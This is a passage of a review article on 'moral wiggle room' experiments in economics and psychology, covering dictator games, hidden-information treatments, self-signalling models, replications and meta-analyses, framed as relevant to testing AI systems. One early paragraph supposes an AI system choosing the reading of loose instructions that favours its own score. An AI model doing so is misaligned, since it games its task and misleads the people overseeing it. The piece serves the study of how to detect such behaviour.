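# Moral wiggle room and self-serving interpretation: the human experiments and what they suggest for testing AI systems

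## Giving, self-image and excuses: the basic concepts

Moral wiggle room is any feature of a situation that lets a person act selfishly without the act clearly counting as selfish. One example is a vague expense rule, such as a company's promise to reimburse "reasonable" meals on business trips. An employee travelling alone orders the tasting menu with wine, decides that a long day of meetings makes it reasonable, and claims the full amount. If the company had set a limit of $40, she would have kept to it or paid the difference herself.

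Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of behaviour in experiments, most of which involve small sums of money and pairs of strangers. Many participants share when the consequences of selfishness are clear, but fewer do when uncertainty or a loose rule gives them an excuse not to. The term "moral wiggle room" comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, a 2007 paper by Kuang, Dana and Weber. They concluded from their experiments that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

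The choice alone does not reveal the reason for it. The employee may have wanted the dinner and found a reading of the policy that allowed it. She may have misunderstood the policy. She may not care about the rule at all, in which case she needed no excuse. Or she may sincerely think that people who travel for work deserve a good meal, and would approve one for anybody. Motive, mistake, indifference and a sincere difference of view are similarly hard to tell apart when an AI system working from loosely worded instructions settles on the reading that favours its own score.

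### The dictator game

Most of the experiments are based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. In an older design, the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing, so a generous offer may only be an attempt to avoid refusal. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, and the players are anonymous and meet only once, so a player who cares only about money should keep all of it.

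Players often give money away even though they would earn more by keeping it all. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of a literature that had grown to more than a hundred published experiments in 25 years. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe the usual pattern as two peaks, one at giving nothing and one at giving half. Confusion does not explain the giving, since in an analysis they cite, over 3,500 dictators who had all correctly identified the choice that would earn them the most still gave away 30.8% on average.

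Economists took these gifts as evidence of a taste for fair outcomes, and wrote that taste into the utility function, the formula that ranks a person's options. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a well-known version in 1999. For two people, with x for one's own money and y for the other person's, it reads:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much a person dislikes being behind and β how much they dislike being ahead. A dictator who keeps x of $10, where x is at least 5, is ahead of the recipient by 2x − 10 dollars. His utility is x − β(2x − 10), so each extra dollar he keeps changes it by 1 − 2β. He therefore keeps everything if β is below one half and gives exactly $5 if it is above. The formula reproduces the two peaks but accounts poorly for the gifts in between. A dictator would give $2, for example, only if his β were exactly one half, in which case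 he would be equally happy with any split that left him at least $5.

Other economists kept the approach but changed which outcomes matter. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed that people care about their share of the total. James Andreoni and John Miller varied the price of giving, so that each token the dictator gave up brought the recipient between a third of a token and four tokens. In their data, 22.7% of dictators were perfectly selfish, 14.2% equalised the payoffs, and 6.2% gave only when the recipient would gain more than the dictator gave up. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found that a wish to raise both players' payoffs could explain 97% of the choices in their experiments, while narrow self-interest could explain 68%. All of these models assume that a person cares only about who ends up with what.

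The results of two small changes to the game are hard to reconcile with that. In 2007, John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5 and let the dictators hand over up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. When he added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, the peak disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% of dictators took the dollar. Someone who prefers $7.50 each to a split of $10 and $5 should still prefer it when a meaner option is added. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes made the other change in 2006 by letting dictators leave, and found that some would pay $1 to avoid the interaction altogether. Those dictators could have stayed and either kept all the money or given some away, so neither wanting the money nor wanting the recipient to have some explains why they paid to leave.

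Researchers disagree about the size of the take-option effect. Engel reported no statistically significant effect across the literature. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, part of an atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann objected in 2014 to how he had coded the option and found a significant effect, but judged the rest of his analysis robust.

Capraro and colleagues conclude that people have moral preferences, meaning preferences for doing what they regard as right, and that these shift with the options on offer and even with the words that describe them. This is a milder conclusion than that people act in bad faith. Once taking is possible, keeping everything is no longer the meanest thing a dictator can do, and he may sincerely see it as acceptable.

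### Risk, ambiguity and vagueness

A person faces risk when she knows the odds and ambiguity when she doesn't. A donor who knows that nine in ten of a charity's parcels arrive faces risk, while one who has no idea how many arrive faces ambiguity. A rule is vague when it has several defensible readings. If someone has promised to give "a fair share" of her income, more data about parcels won't settle how much she should give. Vagueness can remain even when all the facts are known, as when the employee knows the price of her dinner to the cent but can still argue about whether it was reasonable.

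People may find some vagueness to exploit even when they know the odds. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of the psychology, describes an experiment in which children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a mixed pack. Although they knew the proportion of picture cards, more of them expected a picture when pictures earned a point than when pictures lost one. Kunda suggests that in cases like this, people may accept the stated probability but interpret it in the way they prefer. For example, they could take a 60% chance to mean either "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely".

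### Self-image and social image

One reason people want an excuse even when they are free to be selfish is that they care about their image. A person's social image is what they think others believe about their character, and their self-image is what they believe about it themselves. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) define self-image formally in *Identity as Self-Image*. Each person has a type, θ, which might stand for how generous they really are, but does not know θ precisely. Their self-image is their probability distribution over θ at a given moment, and they prefer a flattering one.

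The assumption that people are unsure of their own generosity draws on an older idea in psychology, that people cannot observe their motives directly and infer them from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. This uncertainty makes self-signalling possible, in which people learn what kind of person they are from their choices and choose with that in mind. A flattering belief about oneself may simply be pleasant to hold. It can also be useful, because confidence sustains effort and people find it easier to convince others of qualities they already believe they have.

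Researchers can use anonymity to separate concern for social image from concern for self-image. In a double-blind experiment, not even the experimenter can link a choice to the person who made it. Bénabou and Henkel cite work in which dictators still gave under those conditions, so social image cannot be the whole reason for giving. The remaining gifts could equally reflect concern for self-image or concern for the recipient, and researchers cannot use anonymity to distinguish between the two.

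### Motivated reasoning and its limit

An excuse protects a person's self-image only if that person believes it. Kunda tried to explain how this can happen. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular conclusion. She counts reasoning under either goal as motivated, but in this field "motivated reasoning" usually means the directional kind, in which the reasoner's wishes shape the conclusion.

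Accuracy goals tend to make people more careful. Participants who expected to justify their judgments to others considered more alternatives and gave less weight to first impressions. But accuracy goals don't always improve judgment, because people who trust a faulty method may apply it more thoroughly. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, irrelevant details about a person made participants' predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger among those who expected to justify themselves.

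On her account, people with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and try to combine them into a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer". They adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. The search feels objective to them because they do not notice that they would have recalled different beliefs and rules if they had wanted a different conclusion.

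An experiment by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong suggests that people's wishes can change how they see themselves, but only within limits set by what they already know about themselves. The researchers selected extraverts and introverts and led them to think that either extraversion or introversion was beneficial. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when extraversion was the desirable trait, but in every condition the extraverts rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

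This limit explains why vagueness helps people who want an excuse. David Dunning and colleagues showed in 1989 that people are more likely to call themselves above average on traits open to several interpretations than on precise ones. A person can interpret "sensitive" as whichever kind of sensitivity they have. When the experimenters asked participants to use specific definitions, the tendency shrank. A $40 cap would constrain the employee similarly, because it leaves her nothing to interpret.

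In the 1970s, critics argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be ordinary reasoning from different prior beliefs. Kunda concedes that many of the studies can be reinterpreted this way, but offers one of her own as a stronger case. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men, whom the article did not threaten. Kunda's argument assumes that heavy consumers of both sexes held the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand, which she did not measure directly.

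The economists Bénabou and Tirole treat motivated belief as a trade-off, usually implicit, between accuracy and desirability. In their view, such beliefs resist many kinds of evidence but respond to costs, benefits and stakes. There is no particular reason for an honest misunderstanding to come and go with the stake, meaning what the decision maker stands to gain from one option or reading over another. An experimenter can test for this difference.

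### Spiekermann's four types

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) classifies convenient beliefs by their subject and by who holds them. The subject can be action-facts, which are facts about what an action does, or norm-facts, which are facts about which norm applies and what it requires. A person can try to influence their own beliefs or somebody else's about either kind of fact. The expense claim has a version for each of the four combinations.

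| | One's own beliefs | Other people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Action-facts** | Not asking whether a small client will end up paying for the dinner | Handing in the card total without the itemised bill |
| **Norm-facts** | Deciding that "reasonable" covers a tasting menu | Telling a new manager that everyone on the team claims for wine |

Spiekermann's example for the left-hand column is a frequent flyer who accepts that needless emissions are wrong. He keeps a comfortable view of the action-facts by avoiding articles about the emissions from his flights and enjoying those that say planes are becoming more efficient. He can also tell himself that hardly anyone follows the strict version of the norm, and so conclude that it requires less of him.

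Researchers use the phrase "hiding behind a small cake" for one way people influence what others believe about the facts of their actions. Ockenfels and Peter Werner tested for it in 2012 with the German newspaper *Die Welt* and 701 members of the public. Dictators had either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. Some recipients learned only how much they had received, while others also learned how much the dictator had to divide. A gift of €500 is half of the smaller sum but only a sixth of the larger. With €3,000 to divide, 2.6% of dictators gave exactly €500 when the recipient would find out the total, and 7.6% did so when the recipient would not. These percentages are small, but it is hard to think of a reason for giving exactly €500 out of €3,000 other than wanting to look like someone who had shared €1,000 equally.

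Spiekermann illustrates the remaining type, other people's beliefs about norm-facts, with an imagined cab driver who tells tourists that the locals tip generously. As of 2013, Spiekermann knew of no experiment on this type.

### Motive, mistake, indifference or a sincere difference

The four explanations of a convenient choice predict different behavior, at least in clear-cut cases. A person who is indifferent to the recipient should be just as selfish when the consequences are plain as when they are uncertain. Someone who has misunderstood the situation should make mistakes about as often when the mistake loses them money as when it gains them money. Misunderstanding is common enough to take seriously even in a game as simple as the dictator game. Bénabou and Henkel cite a 2025 finding by Koppel and colleagues that 22% of participants misunderstood important aspects of it.

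A sincere difference of view is harder to rule out. Spiekermann and Arne Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires generosity only when they are certain of the consequences. A dictator who holds this view shares when he knows that keeping the money hurts the recipient, and keeps it when he does not know. He behaves exactly like someone using an excuse, but he is not deceiving anyone, including himself.

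One way to tell them apart is a no-stake control, a condition identical to the test except that the decision maker gains nothing from either option. In the expense case, the employee would judge a stranger's claim for the same dinner. If she rejects it, her stake in her own claim probably influenced her generous reading of "reasonable". If she approves it, the result is less clear, because she may have held the lenient view all along, or she may have talked herself into it over her own dinner and now apply it to everyone.

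## The moral wiggle room experiments and their replications

Kuang and colleagues reduced the dictator game to a choice between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B paid each of them $5. Choosing B cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more, so it suited both people who wanted equal shares and people who wanted the largest total.

In the baseline condition, dictators knew exactly what each option would do, and 74% chose B. The researchers then gave other dictators the same choice, but with an excuse. Some could not see the recipient's payoffs unless they asked, some decided in pairs, and for others, a computer would choose if they took too long.

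### Hidden information

In the hidden-information treatment, dictators still saw that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5. They knew that one of two equally likely payoff tables applied, but not which one.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| **Option B** | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

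Before choosing, a dictator could click a button for free to find out which table applied. Even so, 14 of the 32 dictators (44%) did not look, and 12 of those 14 (86%) took option A. Where interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators chose B, half the share in the baseline. Spiekermann notes that among those who looked and found a conflict, just 25% took A, close to the 26% who took it in the baseline.

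If a dictator has not looked, taking A does the recipient no harm on average, because either option gives the recipient an even chance of $1 or $5. A also pays the dictator a dollar more. Her earlier decision not to look is what hurts the recipient. A dictator who looks and then picks the better option for the recipient raises the recipient's average earnings from $3 to $5. Her own average falls from $6 to $5.50, so each extra dollar for the recipient costs her 25 cents, as in the baseline.

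### Why people who care only about outcomes should look

Suppose a dictator prefers $5 each to a split of $6 and $1, and so chooses B in the baseline. In the hidden-information treatment, she could take A without looking at the recipient's payoffs, or she could look and then take B if their interests conflict and A if they agree.

If interests agree, she ends up with the same $6 and $5 split whether she looks or takes A without looking. If they conflict, looking leads to $5 each, while taking A without looking leads to $6 for her and $1 for the recipient. She has already shown that she prefers $5 each, so looking is never worse for her and is better half the time. Taking B without looking would also give them $5 each if interests conflicted, but if they agreed, she would lose a dollar and the recipient would lose four.

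The Fehr–Schmidt formula gives the same answer. If β measures how much the dictator dislikes being ahead, the $6 and $1 split is worth 6 − 5β to her and the equal split is worth 5, so she chooses B in the baseline if β is above 0.2. Looking is worth 5.5 − 0.5β on average, and choosing A without looking is worth 6 − 3β, so looking is also better if β is above 0.2. For example, a dictator with a β of 0.5 would value looking at 5.25 and not looking at 4.5.

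A purely selfish dictator chooses A whichever payoff table applies, so she gains nothing by looking. If all the selfish dictators and no others declined to look, about 26% of dictators would leave the payoffs unread, and about 74% would still choose B when interests conflicted. The actual figures were 44% and 37%. Another formula defined over outcomes would not explain these results either, because the argument assumes only that a dictator ranks the outcomes and keeps to her ranking.

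Of the dictators who looked and found that the two players' interests were aligned, 10% chose B, which made both players worse off. That choice is hard to explain on any theory and may reflect confusion or inattention. Some dictators may have left the payoffs unread for the same reason.

### Two dictators and a timer

In another treatment, two dictators each chose A or B, and the recipient got the low payment only if both chose A. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains the logic with ice cream. If two people who like vanilla will both get it unless both ask for chocolate, neither has a reason to ask for chocolate. Likewise, a dictator who prefers the equal split has no reason to choose A. If the other dictator chooses B, her own choice makes no difference, and if the other chooses A, she decides the outcome just as she would in the baseline. Yet dictators were less generous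 in this treatment than in the baseline.

Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue in *What's moral wiggle room?* that the result of this treatment is instead due to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could. They point out that a recipient who gets $1 can infer that both dictators were selfish, so the arrangement hides nothing in that case. This seems right, but a selfish dictator still has some cover if her partner chooses B, because the recipient then gets the fair payment and never learns that one of them chose A.

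Fahrenwaldt and colleagues also find gaps in the original theory. Kuang and colleagues treat excuses, feeling less compelled to give and changed norms as interchangeable, but a person can escape blame without thinking the norm has changed. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues would reserve "moral wiggle room" for features of a situation that make the intention behind a choice hard to infer.

The remaining treatment, plausible deniability, gave dictators a time limit. If a dictator had not chosen when the time ran out, a computer picked A or B with equal probability. The recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen a low payment. Again, a dictator who cared only about outcomes had no reason to let the time run out, since the computer might not pick the option she preferred.

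Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010), in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, report that the computer cut off seven of the 29 dictators, although the timer left ample time to choose. Of the other 22, 12 took A, or 55% compared with 26% in the baseline. The 55% may overstate the change, because the seven slow dictators may have been fair-minded people who would have chosen B. But even if all seven had chosen B, 12 of 29, or 41%, would have taken A. Overall, 59% of the outcomes were unfair, partly through bad luck, since that figure implies that the computer picked A for five of the seven.

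### Paying to leave quietly

In these treatments the recipient always knew that somebody had money to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether dictators would pay to keep the recipient from finding out. Forty dictators decided how to divide $10, and 27 chose to give something. Before the recipients heard about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to leave. The recipient would then get nothing and never know there had been money to divide. Eleven dictators left, including nine who had intended to give.

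Preferences about the money alone cannot explain this, but dictators may have left for reasons unrelated to the recipient's opinion. They may have wanted to escape responsibility or to have no decision left to make, or they may have taken the offer as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to accept it.

A second study separated these explanations. In a private version of the game, recipients never learned that a dictator had divided any money, and a note described whatever they received as extra payment for their time. Dictators received the same offer from the experimenters and could still escape the decision by leaving. Only one of 24 left, compared with nine of 21 in a repeat of the original game. This is good evidence that dictators left because of what recipients would otherwise think, so the result concerns social image more than self-image.

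Dana and colleagues suggest a formula in which the recipient's expectations matter:

U = X − m − α · |μ − m|

Here X is the money to divide, m is the gift, μ is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and α is how much it bothers her to fall short of that. Suppose she thinks the recipient expects $5 out of $10. She gives $5 if α is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 5α to her, while leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. She therefore prefers to leave if α is above 0.2, which could explain why a few dictators paid a dollar to leave even though they had planned to give nothing.

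The formula also predicts that everyone who would give will prefer to leave. But across the original game and its repeat, 26 of the 43 dictators who had offered something stayed and gave it. In the private game, 13 of 24 gave money to recipients who expected none. Dana and colleagues accept that some people genuinely care about the recipient's welfare, and these figures support that.

### Does fairness demand less under uncertainty?

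Some dictators who choose not to look at the payoffs may sincerely think they are obliged to make a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Spiekermann and Weiss (2016) built a model around this possibility in *Objective and subjective compliance*.

They distinguish two ways of following a norm. For an objective complier, the right action depends on the facts, whether or not she knows them, while for a subjective complier it depends on what she believes. They add that norms are often coarse, meaning that they require the same action across a wide range of beliefs and a different one only when a person is nearly certain.

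If a subjective complier follows a coarse norm of this kind, a 50% chance that interests conflict may not oblige her to give up anything. Looking can then only cost her money. If interests conflict, she will have to choose B, and if they agree, she may take A, which she was already free to do. But an objective complier wants all the information she can get, because she cares about doing what the facts require.

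On this account, a subjective complier avoids information that can only increase what she owes and seeks information that can only reduce it, so she does not prefer ignorance for its own sake. Spiekermann and Weiss give the example of an employer who believes that good work deserves a bonus and must decide how much to pay a departing employee. She can ask for references from a client who likes the employee and would report only good work, or from one who dislikes him and would report only bad work. Both clients are truthful, but they often fail to reply. An employer who wants to save money without breaking the norm asks only the hostile client, because a bad report lets her pay less, and if he doesn't reply, she learns too little to change what she owes.

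Spiekermann and Weiss tested the model with a dictator game in which dictators could choose what to learn about how deserving the recipient was. They found that people selected information strategically. This is evidence against the idea that people value ignorance for its own sake, but it does not show that the selective dictators were sincere, because someone looking for an excuse would also select information strategically.

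A better test would be a no-stake control, in which experimenters describe the hidden-information game to people who earn nothing from it and ask whether a dictator who leaves the payoffs unread and takes A has behaved fairly. If most say yes, enough people sincerely hold that view to explain at least some of the original result. If most say no, yet similar people leave the payoffs unread when they are dictators, their own stake is probably affecting their judgment.

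Such a test should ask about the decision not to look separately from the choice of A. A person might think that A is acceptable when nobody can know the consequences, but that a dictator who can find out for free ought to do so. Spiekermann defends such a duty where the information is easy to get and would help a well-meaning person act better, though he and Weiss deliberately leave such duties out of their model.

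### A double-blind replication

Dictators might also have left the payoffs unread for more mundane reasons. Clicking took a little effort and delayed the payment, and people tend to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts. In a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) changed the procedure to address these possibilities.

They recruited 54 students at Emory University and replaced the computers with folders. A dictator in their hidden-information treatment had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. Opening either folder took the same effort and time. To make the experiment double-blind, they had dictators take their own money from an envelope and drop the recipient's share into a box.

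| | Original (2007) | Double-blind (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose B in the baseline | 74% | 78% |
| Left the payoffs unread | 44% | 53% |
| Chose B with hidden information, when interests conflicted | 37% | 22% |
| Took A after looking and finding a conflict | 25% | 60% |

The main pattern held, so neither the effort of clicking nor concern about the experimenter's opinion seems to account for it. The last row shows a difference: most of Larson and Capra's dictators who looked and found a conflict still chose selfishly. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators may have felt safe being selfish because recipients could not be sure whether they had looked. The difference was not statistically significant and involved only a handful of people.

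The whole experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with seven of nine dictators choosing B in the baseline and two of the nine who faced a conflict with hidden information. Larson and Capra report a p-value of 0.028 for this comparison. With nine in each group, that is the result of a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The experiment is useful as a check on the procedure but provides little information about the size of the effect.

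### The pooled effect

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) was the first meta-analysis of willful ignorance. It pooled results from studies covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants left easily available information unread, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information.

In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two members of the team write that the data came from 22 published studies. When participants knew the consequences, 55% chose the altruistic option, and when they had to ask, 39% did. They also report that 60% of those who stayed ignorant and 36% of those who looked made the selfish choice. Those figures would imply that about 54% were altruistic overall, not 39%, so they probably come from different sets of decisions and should not be combined.

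The share of people who leave the information unread is close to the original 44%, but the pooled estimate of the effect on generosity is less than half the original one. In the original experiment, the share choosing B fell by 37 points when interests conflicted. Small early studies often overestimate effects because striking results are more likely to be published and noticed.

The original and pooled data give different estimates of how much human generosity depends on appearances. In the original data, the share of fair choices fell by half when dictators had an excuse. In the pooled data, the share of altruistic choices fell from 55% to 39%, so about seven in ten remained. The pooled results fit the view that most generosity withstands this excuse, though some of the remaining generosity may also depend on image, because some people who want an excuse may not find this one appealing.

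### How much the results vary

Results varied widely between studies around the 40% average. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) looked at 14 of the articles in the meta-analysis, all of which used the hidden-information game. The share of participants who did not look at the payoffs ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, and exceeded one third in 11 of the 14 articles. In total, 1,492 of 3,332 participants did not look.

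Grossman and Hua list replications of the behaviour on paper and on computers, with students and online workers, with and without time pressure, and with charities as recipients. Some participants have even given up money to remain ignorant. But the results also depend on default settings, and small changes in design can have large effects. In some pilot studies, minor changes to the wording altered how many people looked at the information. In one experiment, for reasons nobody has explained well, far fewer people left it unread after they had stated their beliefs about what others would do.

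Some studies have found no effect. Grossman and Hua mention null results among Norwegian participants, in donation settings and in games based on trust. Van der Weele and colleagues report one such null result in detail. They added the timer from the plausible-deniability treatment to two games in which the second player responds to the first player's action.

In the trust game, the first player could send money to the second, and the experimenters tripled it. The second player could then return enough to make their earnings equal, or keep everything. In the other game, the first player could take money from the second, who could pay to punish the first. Half of the 256 participants had the timer. As before, the first player would not learn whether the second player or the computer had made the decision.

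Having the timer as an excuse made no detectable difference to how often second players returned money or punished. They let the time run out, leaving the computer to decide, in only two of 256 decisions, whereas the computer had cut off seven of 29 dictators in the original experiment.

With 64 second players in each condition, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the 15.6 points in the meta-analysis, but it was less likely to miss one as large as the original timer effect, a rise in selfish choices from 26% to 55%. Van der Weele and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to return favours and punish harm is more stable than their generosity towards strangers. If they are right, people may use excuses less readily in ordinary life than in the dictator game, because in ordinary life they usually know something about how the other person has treated them.

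## Why people leave free information unread

A dictator who prefers $5 each to a split of $6 and $1 should look at the recipient's payoffs when looking is free, yet many people with that preference don't. They may avoid looking because learning that the extra dollar would leave the recipient with less would force them to choose between the money and a good opinion of themselves. Or they may be in a hurry, confused or not thinking about the recipient's payoffs. In each case the dictator leaves those payoffs unread and usually takes the option that pays her more, so researchers have had to change the game to tell these reasons apart.

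### A model of self-signalling

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, adapted one of Bénabou and Tirole's models of self-signalling to the hidden-information game. A journal published the final version as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017). In a simplified form, the dictator's utility is:

U = own money + θ · (recipient's money) + E[θ | choice]

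Here θ is the dictator's generosity, meaning how much she values a dollar in the recipient's hands. The last term is her image, which is the θ an observer would expect her to have after seeing whether she looked, what she found and what she chose. Nobody else sees all this, so the observer is the dictator herself at a later time. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* compares this to having two selves, one of whom looks back at the choice with imperfect recall.

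The observer's expectations have to match what people do. For instance, if only generous people choose the fair option, the observer must take that choice as a sign of generosity.

Suppose that 10% of dictators are selfish (θ = 0), 60% are moderate (θ = 0.20), and 30% are generous (θ = 0.26). The payoffs are the ones Kuang and colleagues used. When interests conflict, option A gives the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B gives each of them $5.

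If the moderate and generous dictators choose B and the selfish ones choose A, then B signals an average θ of (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.26) / 0.9 = 0.22, and A signals a θ of 0. A moderate dictator gets 5 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.22 = 6.22 from B and 6 + 0.20 × 1 + 0 = 6.20 from A, so she chooses B, the fair option. If she didn't care about her image, she would choose A, because she would get 6.20 from A and 6.00 from B.

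Now suppose the recipient's payoffs are hidden unless the dictator chooses to look. Suppose also that the selfish and moderate dictators take A without looking, while the generous ones look, then take B if interests conflict and A if they agree. Not looking signals an average θ of (0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.17, and looking signals 0.26. A moderate dictator who takes A without looking earns $6 and gives the recipient $3 on average, which is worth 6 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.17 = 6.77. If she looks and chooses fairly, she earns $5.50 on average and the recipient always gets $5, which is worth 5.50 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.26 = 6.76, so she prefers not to look.

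The other dictators also behave as supposed in the example. In the table, anyone who looks, finds a conflict and still chooses A counts as selfish.

| | Selfish (θ = 0) | Moderate (θ = 0.20) | Generous (θ = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full information:** take A | **6.00** | 6.20 | 6.26 |
| **Full information:** take B | 5.22 | **6.22** | **6.52** |
| **Hidden information:** take A without looking | **6.17** | **6.77** | 6.95 |
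| **Hidden information:** look, then be fair | 5.76 | 6.76 | **7.06** |
| **Hidden information:** look, then take A regardless | 6.13 | 6.73 | 6.91 |

These dictators have the same preferences in both games, but when interests conflict, 90% are fair with full information and 30% are fair when they have to look for it. With full information, choosing B costs a moderate dictator 0.20 materially and improves her image by 0.22, so she chooses it. With hidden information, looking costs her 0.10 on average, because interests conflict half the time, but it improves her image by only 0.09, so she doesn't look. Not looking damages her image less than openly taking A, because most people who don't look are moderates like her.

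This also explains how ignorance can work as an excuse even when it is obviously deliberate. Executives of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, pleaded ignorance of fraud at their trial, although they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounts. The judge warned jurors to be sceptical of such excuses. In the model, sceptical observers think less of someone who doesn't look, but still think better of her than of someone who knowingly does harm. A moderate dictator can truthfully say that she would have been fair if she had known, because after looking and finding a conflict she would get 6.26 from B and 6.20 from A.

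Whether ignorance works as an excuse depends on how people interpret it. If everyone regarded not looking as proof of selfishness, a moderate dictator would get 6.60 from not looking and 6.71 from looking. Even selfish dictators would look, hoping to find that their interests matched the recipient's. Grossman and van der Weele acknowledge that their model allows such an outcome, in which nobody who cares about their image stays ignorant as long as looking costs little or nothing. The full-information game in the example also has a second stable outcome, in which the moderates take A. The model therefore shows only that self-signalling can produce the observed pattern.

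In their own, more general version, generosity varies continuously, image has its own weight in the formula, and a separate group cares about neither their image nor the recipient. If a conflict is likely enough, there can be a cut-off value of θ below which people who care about their image stay ignorant and above which they look. More people stay ignorant than would be selfish with full information only if image matters enough and enough of the purely selfish people look out of curiosity. Their curiosity makes looking a weaker sign of generosity, so the moderates lose less by not looking.

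### Tests of the self-signalling model

Grossman and van der Weele's first test, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, varied when dictators could find out the payoffs. Some played the usual game, in which they could reveal the payoffs before choosing. Others first had to state what they would do under each of the two payoff tables, and could then find out which one applied.

Someone who cares only about outcomes should look more often before choosing than afterwards, because the information is still useful then. The self-signalling model predicts the opposite if people are reasonably curious. A dictator who has already said what she would do in a conflict has shown what kind of person she is, so ignorance no longer protects her self-image. In the experiment, 54% of dictators did not look when they could do so before choosing, compared with 26% when they could do so afterwards.

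This is hard to explain with preferences about money alone. It is weaker evidence against inattention, because stating a choice for each table makes a dictator think about both, which could easily make her more curious about which one is real. The stated choices were also somewhat more selfish than the model would suggest. When interests conflicted, 54% of those who stated a choice for each table took A, compared with 35% of those who played with full information, although the difference was not statistically significant.

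In the second test, at Goethe University Frankfurt, dictators had to click either to reveal the payoffs or to keep them hidden. Revealing them cost €0.50 in one version, keeping them hidden cost €0.50 in another, and both were free in the third. People left the payoffs hidden more often as the price of information rose, and some paid to keep them hidden. Laziness poorly explains why someone would click a button and give up money to avoid knowing. But these people may have been paying to avoid a difficult decision rather than to avoid thinking badly of themselves.

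The model also requires that people judge a selfish choice less harshly when it is made in ignorance, and several experiments support this. Recipients in Frankfurt rated selfish dictators more favourably if they had chosen not to know the consequences. Grossman and van der Weele also cite Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, whose participants judged a selfish choice more socially appropriate when the decision maker had avoided the information, and Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch, who found that people rejected unequal offers less often when the person making the offer had done the same. These results show that other people accept ignorance as an excuse, but not how often people who leave information unread are thinking about their image.

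### Are the people who look more generous?

To study motives, Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis compared people whom experimenters had told the consequences of their choice with people who had chosen to find out. Linh Vu reports in an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that those who had chosen to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic. She argues that if only distraction or confusion stopped people from looking, those who looked would be no more generous than anyone else.

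The result is good evidence that the decision to look is related to generosity, but the reason could be simpler than concern for image. If purely selfish people tend not to look because they have nothing to gain, those who do look will be more generous on average, even if nobody is making excuses. In Scientific American, members of the team write that confusion, laziness "or even indifference" alone could not have produced the difference. This seems right about confusion, and about laziness if lazy people are as generous as others, but not about indifference to the recipient.

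The size of the difference also suggests that many people who don't look are neither purely selfish nor indifferent. If 40% of people don't look, and those who do are 7 points more generous than average, then those who don't would be about 10.5 points less generous than average if someone told them the consequences, assuming that choosing to look does not itself make people more generous. With 55% of people altruistic when told, about 45% of the non-lookers would have been altruistic too. These people could be like the moderates in the example, or they could be fair-minded people who weren't paying attention.

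tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision*, object to another inference in the meta-analysis. Vu and colleagues took the selfish choices of people who stayed ignorant as a sign of selfish motives. But anyone who hasn't looked has no plausible reason to take B, so someone who skipped the information because she was tired would choose A just as readily as someone who wanted an excuse.

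### The no-stake control

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the role of image more directly by removing the reason for having an excuse. Their no-stake control kept the same two options, payoff tables and buttons, but the money that would have gone to the decision maker went to another participant, so her choice affected only two strangers' payments. If she cared about appearing fair, she could look at the payoffs and choose the fair option without giving up any money. Concern for her image therefore could not give her a reason to avoid looking, though it might give her a reason to look.

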